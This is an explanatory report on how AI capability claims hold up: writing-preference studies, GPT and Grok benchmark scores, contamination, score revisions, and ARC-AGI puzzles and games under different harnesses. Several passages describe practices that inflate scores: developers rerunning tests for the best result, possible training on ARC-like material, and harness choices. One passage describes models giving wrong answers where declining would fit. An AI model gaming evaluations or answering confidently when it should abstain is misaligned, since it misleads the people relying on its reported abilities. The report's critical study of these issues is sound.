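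| Readers | Better written: prompted model | Better written: fine-tuned model | Closer to the author's style: prompted model | Closer to the author's style: fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

The trained writers clearly rejected the prompted models' prose, while general readers slightly preferred it. The writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers' slight preference is therefore an average across people with very different tastes.

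Fine-tuning changed the trained writers' verdict, and clichés were part of the reason. A program that detects AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and before fine-tuning the writers had tended to mark down the passages that were easiest to detect. This suggests that GPT-4o could already produce better prose than it did by default. The comparison was not quite even, though, because each fine-tuned model had trained on an author's complete works, while the brief gave the writers only 20 excerpts. The brief also specified what would happen in each passage, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model can plan a novel.

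Readers also favored AI writing in less controlled tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and AI, and 54% preferred the AI text. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that 964 readers rated short stories by GPT-5 and four established authors on the same subject, and GPT-5 came out ahead.

Blinding matters in these studies because labels can change the result. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each. Readers chose which of the two better fitted the intended style. They picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Correct labels therefore turned a narrow win for GPT-4 into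 a narrow loss. The gap between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points for human readers and 34.3 points when 13 AI models did the judging. The models' larger bias is a problem for developers who use them to grade creative work.

Other studies disagree about the size of this effect. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that 1,682 adults in an experiment rated ChatGPT's stories above human ones, but also rated any story higher if they believed a person had written it. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short fiction. But it had only about 250 readers and could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Haverals and Martin measured.

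### Uniform output

A reader who sees one good story can't tell whether the model would write much the same story next time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its main example, models were asked to "Write a metaphor involving time", and their answers supposedly fell into two groups.

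Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the answers with several methods, none of which supported the two groups. They also object to using the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, because two metaphors about time will nearly always resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. For a comparison with human ability, the natural baseline would be the variety that the same number of people produce from the same request.

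Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which contradicts the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that only changes to training will help. Training does seem to be part of the cause. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares very short stories by models at different stages of training and finds that post-training makes their writing more predictable. This result and GPT-4o's improvement after training on a single author's books suggest that much of the blandness comes from how developers teach models to respond, and less from a limit on what the networks can write.

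## Benchmark scores of GPT and Grok models

A benchmark fixes its tasks and scoring rule before any model attempts them, which leaves less room for disagreement than judging which story is better. xAI and OpenAI have cited benchmark scores to support claims of expert-level or general intelligence. The scores show large, rapid gains, but whether they support those claims depends on which tasks a benchmark includes, whether the model saw them in training, and how the testers ran the model and awarded credit.

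### Grok 4 and Humanity's Last Exam

At xAI's livestreamed launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk said the model was "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, he raised this within minutes to "Ph.D. level in everything", and then to better than Ph.D. level. He also conceded that the model could lack common sense.

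xAI's main evidence was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions on academic knowledge and reasoning. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that nearly 1,000 experts created it and that its subjects range from the classics to quantum chemistry. One sample question that the organisers published asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is a single number, so it is easy to grade, but few people outside bird anatomy would know where to start.

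Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several agents work on a problem, reached 44.4%. The closest competitors, also with tools, were Google's Gemini at 26.9% and OpenAI's o3 at 24.9%.

Musk's comparison with graduate students is probably true in a narrow sense. No student knows bird anatomy, quantum chemistry and ancient languages, so Grok 4 would likely outscore any single student on the whole exam. But an ornithology student might beat it on the questions about birds. A doctorate also consists mostly of work that the exam leaves out, such as choosing a problem and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. The claim of "Ph.D. level in everything" is harder to defend, because specialists wrote the questions and Grok 4 missed three out of four without tools.

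Early users also found it less impressive on some ordinary tasks. Alex Olteanu, an editor at the education company DataCamp, praised its mathematics and programming but said it fell short when asked to analyse a 170-page PDF. Others reported simple coding mistakes. These are only anecdotes, but they concern work that a graduate student could do and that Humanity's Last Exam does not test.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

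OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further than Musk, saying "welcome to the AGI era" at a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. AGI Society quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Neither he nor Jensen Huang, who declared that AGI had arrived, tied the claim to a test, so the published scores are the natural place to look for support. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists these results for the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

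| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer specialists' questions in many fields | not listed | 57.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary computer programs | 65.7% | 72.6% |
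| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automate business processes | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do professional work with many steps | 53.6% | 59.3% |

Astra made large gains over Sol in practical work. It more than doubled Sol's score in automation and scored about 20 points higher in terminal work. It also improved sharply at turning printed string quartets into machine-readable notation, scoring 0.84 against Sol's 0.19 on a scale where 1 is a perfect transcription.

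The scores in the table don't rank Astra's abilities, because each benchmark's designers chose how hard to make it. Easier automation tasks would have given the same model a higher score. Judging whether Astra is better at mathematics than at office work by human standards would require people's scores on the same tasks, which the table doesn't include. The table does support the weaker conclusion that a task's difficulty for people is a poor predictor of its difficulty for Astra, since the model solved nearly all of a set of problems that most mathematicians couldn't solve but failed at more than half of the automation tasks.

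Independent test results were less favorable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did worse than Sol on customer support for a bank, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. OpenAI had reported 100% on a test of finding specific passages in very long texts, but a model can find the right passages and still reason badly about them. The next day, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private questions, and Astra then tied with Fable 5.1 for first place (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The change in tasks is the most likely reason, so a five-point gap on such an index can depend on which tests it includes.

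AGI Society took the claims more literally and compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed for AGI over the decades. Several require much more than text. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether machines could do the jobs that people do for pay. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said they would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. For Turing's imitation game, AGI Society found results only for earlier GPT models, and it found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

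AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with what OpenAI's other systems can do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that came from a stronger internal model. Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. A company's systems may together cover many abilities without any one of them being general. Astra's own scores are good evidence of broad skill in work done on a computer, but little evidence of how it would do on the remaining tests on AGI Society's list.

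### Figures that changed after the launch

OpenAI also revised some of its figures during and after the launch. It published, withdrew and republished the announcement on the same afternoon, and Forlini (2026) compared archived copies in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

| Published figure | First copy, 3 September | After republication | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
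| Astra, internal hallucination test | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal hallucination test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

A later version of the announcement again gives 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 5.5% for Sol on the internal ExploitBench. Astra's mathematics score never changed, but its lead over Fable 5.1 temporarily appeared twice as large as before. Other edits favoured Anthropic, raising its two models' scores on a medical benchmark by between one and two points each.

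OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the harness and the run, and that the edits were meant to give its best estimates. It attributed Sol's 11.5% to a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was not surprised by the late edits, but thought companies should say what has changed whenever they revise a score.

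The small number of problems makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible for the mathematics scores. Nearly all the published percentages for FrontierMath Tier 4 are consistent with a test of 41 problems. On such a test, Astra's 97.6% is 40 correct answers, Fable 5.1's 87.8% is 36, and its temporary 78% is 32. The difference between Fable 5.1's two scores is therefore four problems, which could easily change from one run to another. Astra's lead of almost ten points is also four problems, which weakens the original comparison.

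The harness can change a score far more than a rerun does, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and so can the instructions. FrontierCode, for example, is a programming benchmark that gives credit for code that the maintainers of a real project would accept, so style and restraint count as well as correctness. OpenAI ran Astra on it with a message telling the model to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated changes, and to follow the project's conventions. Astra scored 64.5% and Sol 60.6%. OpenAI says that it did not optimise the message for the benchmark and that its Codex programming tool contains similar instructions. But the message covers several of the qualities that FrontierCode rewards, so it may account for some of the difference.

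Companies also publish different figures for the same competitor. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 55.8%, 2.1 points behind Astra, while SpaceXAI lists it at 57.9%, the same score as Astra. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical reasoning, the two companies' figures for Fable 5.1 are 58.1% and 62.1%. In OpenAI's run, another Claude model answered any question that Anthropic's safeguards blocked Fable 5.1 from answering. Small leads in a company's launch table therefore deserve little weight, but a gap as wide as the one between Astra and Sol in terminal work is unlikely to disappear under another reasonable set-up.

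### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because people discuss test questions online and developers collect web pages by the billion. To avoid this problem, Microsoft's researchers made up their own tasks for GPT-4. Outsiders could not check Grok 4 for contamination either, because xAI launched it without disclosing its training data, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* notes.

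One defence is to keep the questions private. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath from new, unpublished problems, and GPT-4 scored less than 2% on them. OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% when OpenAI unveiled it in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI not to reveal this until o3 was unveiled. Outsiders therefore had to trust the company that stood to gain from the result, though the secrecy does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

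Another defence is to test models on material newer than their training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Security researchers often publish detailed accounts of such flaws, so a model's training data may include the solution. OpenAI acknowledged this concern and built a version from flaws reported between June and August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the standard benchmark and 39.0% on the newer version, while Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

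A drop of this size is consistent with contamination, although the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit or the scoring stricter. Better recall of old flaws can't explain Astra's whole advantage over Sol, because its lead grew from 21.5 points on the standard version to 33.5 on the new one. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. It is therefore skilled at finding attacks, but 100% is a poor estimate of how often it would succeed with flaws it has not seen before.

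Another problem is saturation, when the best scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates the models. On GPQA Diamond, all six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Harder tasks can reveal gaps between models that score about the same on an easier version. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Grok 4.6 at 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in line with the leading models. On version 3.0, which has harder tasks, Grok 4.6 scored 26.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5%. A month later, SpaceXAI listed Grok 4.6 at 20.3% on version 4.0.

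When models saturate a benchmark, testers replace its tasks. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes one such change, from tests of knowledge to harder business tasks. GPT-5.2 led the index at the time with a score of 51. The index has since reached version 5.0.1, with nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. These revisions keep it useful for comparing current models but make it a bad record of progress, because the same score on two versions reflects different achievements.

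### The uneven profile of Grok 4.6

Musk made a more modest claim for Grok 4.5 than he had for Grok 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him calling it "an Opus-class model", which compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus models rather than with people. This claim was easier to test and closer to the evidence. In its ranking of coding agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Grok 4.5 level with GPT-5.5 and below Claude Fable 5.

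SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, released a month after Grok 4.5, shows how much a model's ranking can vary with the task.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Grok 4.6 | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | Answer questions about workplace documents | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce professional documents and analyses | 1753 Elo | 1849 Elo |
| EEBench | Design circuits and chips | 60.0% | 61.6% |
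| CADGenBench | Build 3D engineering models from descriptions | 40.9% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 26.0% | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | Finish programming projects that take hours | 31.9% | 50.0% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Carry out legal assignments from client files | 15.8% | 12.9% |

Elo is a rating system from chess. Judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the difference in rating predicts how often each will win. Grok 4.6 is rated 96 points below Claude Opus 5, which on the usual scale means that judges would prefer Grok's work about 37% of the time.

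Grok 4.6 was weakest on long technical jobs. Five other models beat it on SWE-Marathon, while its legal score, though the lowest percentage in the table, was the best of the five models listed. SpaceXAI may have slightly understated the model's performance on technical jobs, since Grok 4.6 ran at its "high" setting and most competitors ran at their maximum. But on EEBench the next setting up added only seven points, which is less than half the gaps on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and SWE-Marathon.

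Legal scores are low for every model largely because of the scoring rule. Experts write a list of criteria for each assignment, such as identifying a particular clause or citing the correct document, and the model gets credit only if it meets all of them. Suppose an assignment has 30 criteria and the model has a 94% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all 30 is

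0.94³⁰ ≈ 0.16

A model with a 94% chance of meeting each criterion would score 94% if the testers gave partial credit, but about 16% under the all-or-nothing rule, close to Grok 4.6's actual result. Small improvements have large effects under this rule, since raising the chance to 97% would raise the score to 40%.

In practice, a model's failures are not independent. A model that meets 94% of the criteria overall would complete 94% of the assignments perfectly if all its mistakes fell in the other 6%, but it would score zero if it made at least one mistake in every assignment. A single requirement that a model habitually overlooks can therefore sharply lower its score. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 2.5% on the legal benchmark. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law and also requires every criterion to be met, Sol scored 56.7% and Grok 4.6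 scored 57.5%.

The better scoring rule depends on how people will use the work. A draft with two omissions may be valuable to a lawyer who plans to check it anyway, but may not be to a client who receives it without review. The all-or-nothing score is closer to what an employer would need to know before removing the human reviewer, while partial credit is a better measure of how much the model can contribute.

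Counting ties with wins can also make a result look better. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals" on well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. It based this claim on a GDPval score of 70.9%, which included both wins and ties. If 25% of the comparisons had been ties, the model would have won 45.9% and lost 29.1%. That would still be a strong result, but "matches or outperforms" would describe it better.

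### Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 in September 2026, less than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra. It narrowed the gap in terminal work, scoring 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, nearly double Grok 4.6's score. Its legal score rose from 15.8% to 19.6%. On EEBench, SpaceXAI lists an increase from 53.0% to 64.0%, but this compares Grok 4.7 at its "xhigh" setting with Grok 4.6 at "high". Grok 4.6 scored 60.0% at "xhigh", so about four points of the increase came from the new model and the other seven from the extra reasoning.

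Four benchmarks allow a comparison with Astra. The figures come from OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Programming | 74.1% | 71.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs at the command line | 57.9% | 38.0% |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| GDPval | Professional documents | 1542 Elo | 1695 Elo |

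Astra is far ahead on command-line tasks. Grok 4.7 leads on professional documents by enough that judges would prefer its work about 71% of the time. The difference in programming is too small to matter much. No one could predict this pattern from a single overall score.

Comparing Elo scores from different dates can be misleading. SpaceXAI's chart for Grok 4.7 lists Grok 4.6 at 1605, but Grok 4.6's model card had listed it at 1753 a month earlier. Comparing the older figure with Grok 4.7's 1695 would make the new model look worse. An Elo rating depends on the other models being rated and the version of the test, so only ratings from the same chart are comparable.

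OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. It gained nine points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work done with a computer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the pair as "a new standard for professional work", a narrower claim than that of an AGI era ten weeks earlier.

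Independent results confirm the gains in science. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on the index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on Terminal-Bench-Science and second on a set of hard physics problems. It also scored 79 on an early test of understanding, planning and acting in the physical world, compared with 75 for Fable 5.2, though most of the tasks are basic.

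On the firm's coding index, however, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of Sol's decline came from questions about existing software, where the newer version left out key facts more often.

Artificial Analysis also gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%. This isn't comparable with the 4.2% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra or the 1.7% that SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.6, because the tests and the rules for calculating the rate differ. Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by the number of questions that it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines to answer the other 200, it has given wrong answers to 20% of all the questions, but its hallucination rate is 50% (200 of 400). A model can therefore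 answer more questions correctly than nearly all its competitors, as GPT-6.2 Astra does on this test, and still often give a wrong answer when it should decline.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers of GPT-6.2 also complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing a task and gave confusing replies, despite their high scores. OpenAI answered that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, and acknowledged that it could still make the models better to use. A model can finish more tasks on average and still fail in ways that annoy people, so the complaints don't refute the scores. But a user who has to notice that the model has stopped early and tell it to continue is doing part of the work, whereas a benchmark score is meant to measure what the model does alone.

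## Tests on unfamiliar puzzles and games

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that models could not practise for them during training, as they do for office work and programming. Every task has its own rule, which the test-taker must work out during the test, and none requires language or specialist facts. The design follows from his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. In spring 2026, every leading model failed the third version, a set of games without instructions. By September, one model had a nearly perfect score, though only with the right harness.

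### Grid puzzles

The first two versions use coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The table shows a small invented puzzle in this format. Digits stand for colours, 0 is an empty cell and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 |
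| Second example | 0 0 0 / 2 3 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 3 2 / 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 4 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

The first example fits at least three rules: rotating the grid a quarter-turn clockwise, sliding every colour to the right edge, or mirroring the grid from left to right. In the second example, rotating would have moved the 2 to the top row, and sliding would have kept the 2 to the left of the 3. Only mirroring fits both examples, so the answer is 4 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 0.

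Real puzzles are harder, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles assume only ideas that children usually have by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count a few of them. Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, solved 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle, so all of them are solvable, but a typical person might not solve them all.

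Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of it by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%. Larger language models made little difference until OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason before answering. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, and by November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. Grok 4.6 scored 67.1% and its successor, Grok 4.7, only 61.4%.

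Part of this progress may come from practice. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the model grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither the test nor any colours. But the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI puzzles use for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. Keeping the test puzzles secret is not enough to prevent such practice, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, a secret puzzle looks much like one the model has practised. Chollet and colleagues could not say how much this had raised the scores, or whether it was deliberate.

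Very small networks also do surprisingly well. One with 7 million weights, a tiny fraction of a language model's size, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that another, with 76 million, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. These networks can only solve grid puzzles, so a high score is poor evidence of general ability by itself, though it may add to other evidence about a model that also writes programs.

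### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) prints the model's complete instructions, which tell it only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit a move. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

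In the game cd82, for example, a player who tries the controls soon finds that ACTION3 rotates a container and ACTION5 makes it pour or dip paint. To make progress, the player must guess that the aim is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner, and realise that the container's orientation determines which side receives the paint. The solution is to turn the container the right way before dipping it. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

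ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all six levels on their first attempt. The foundation tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco and kept only games that at least two people had completed, which is the basis of its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. But on the 25 games that ARC Prize has published, people completed the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

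ARC Prize scores how efficiently a player learns, as well as whether the player finishes. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among first-time players who completed that level. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. No level can count for more than 115%. Later levels have more weight, because a player may get through the first one by luck. The table works through an invented game of six levels.

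| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 50 | not finished | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.5 and the weights to 21, so the model gets 26% for the game, although it finished two-thirds of the levels. Its score could have been at most 10/21, or 48%, even if it had played the first four levels as efficiently as possible. The model's total score is the average of its scores on all the games.

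This rule makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that scores 5% may have failed nearly everything, or it may have finished many levels slowly. People also score well below 100% on average, because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the published games. The score measures how much experience of a game a model needs, but not how much computation it uses between moves.

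### The scores, by harness

ARC Prize runs the games in its standard harness and in the Provider Adapter, which uses features that a model's developer built for managing long conversations. The percentages in the table are for private games.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not reported |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.32% | not reported |
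| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.11% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* does not identify which harness, the standard one or the adapter, produced each score. It began reporting scores from both in September 2026, so the July and August scores for Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 should come from the standard harness. Its 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is almost certainly from the adapter, because Faisal gives 81.2% as that model's score with the standard harness.

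Grok 4.7, released after both harnesses were in use, scored 10.05% with one of them, far below GPT-6 Astra whichever it was. If it was the adapter, the gap is about 90 points. If it was the standard harness, Grok 4.7 did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol had done in July. Grok's scores had nonetheless risen quickly, from 0.10% for Grok 4.20 in March.

GPT scores in the same type of harness rose from 0.43% to 7.78% to 62.7%, so most of GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over its predecessors did not depend on the adapter. The adapter does change the order of the leading models, since Fable 5.2 is ahead of Astra in the standard harness and slightly behind it with the adapter.

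Skill at grid puzzles was a poor predictor of skill at games. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, they scored 2.55% and 72.44%. A difference in harness might explain some of that roughly 70-point gap, but probably not all of it. Exploring an unknown system seems to be a separate ability from finding a rule in the examples provided.

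### What the harness lets a model remember

GPT-5.6 Sol's result on ARC-AGI-3 looked very embarrassing in July 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called it "scandalous" for the kind of model that was refuting mathematical conjectures. OpenAI also found the result puzzling, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed much of it on the harness.

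The standard harness sends the model the current grid as text. The model reasons in private, then writes a reply that ends with its next action. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the history, but discards the private reasoning. On the next move, the model has access to its past actions and any notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. In the version OpenAI examined, the harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so this leaves room for 42 grids at most. The sixth level of one game, vc33, takes a person about 50 actions, so the record of a level's first moves could be deleted before the model finishes it.

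OpenAI changed two settings. The first preserved the model's private reasoning between moves. The second, called compaction, summarised a conversation that had grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. With both, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again on every move. OpenAI clearly stood to gain from this finding, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra have since confirmed that such features matter a great deal.

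ARC Prize reported those tests in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two familiar scores were obtained at different reasoning settings. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness at "max" and 99.9% with the adapter at "high". The standard harness gave 54.8% at "high". With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off, where it scored 35.2% in the standard harness. With reasoning off, the adapter should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from compaction.

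ARC Prize argues that a general intelligence should be able to cope with the standard harness. The model gets all the information it needs to solve each game and can keep notes, and every company's model works under the same conditions. The foundation also had good reason to distrust more sophisticated harnesses. In early tests, a Duke University harness that let the model analyse its history with Python code raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had built the harness around three published games, so the 97.1% score partly reflected their own intelligence.

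Specialised harnesses have become much stronger since then. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test its predictions against what had happened and use it to plan. With this method GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the published games, two months before Astra. These games are easier than the private ones, and the researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better result. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) later scored 75.56% on a competition leaderboard with an openly available model running on a single graphics card without internet access. That system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. A good learning procedure can evidently make up for a weaker model, at least in a domain the procedure's designers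 know.

The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about games. It keeps a model's reasoning and summarises long conversations, which is useful in almost any extended task, and OpenAI says it trains its models and runs them in its products this way. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapter is probably the fairer test of whether a complete system can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard harness is useful for the narrower purpose of testing how well models manage on written notes alone, though it may favour models that happened to be trained to take good notes. Outsiders can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, however, so they can't check what a model remembered.

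### How the models played

Before OpenAI published its explanation, ARC Prize had examined 160 recorded attempts by two earlier models. It reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the models usually identified what their actions did. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that ACTION3 rotated the container, and by the sixth that ACTION5 poured paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the target pattern, and scored zero.

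The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 interpreted cd82 in terms of games about falling sand and flooding a board with colour, and it mistook another game, ls20, for Breakout. It then used its actions to test rules from those games. GPT-4 failed in a similar way in the 2023 study, when it called reversed text functions as if they worked in the usual way.

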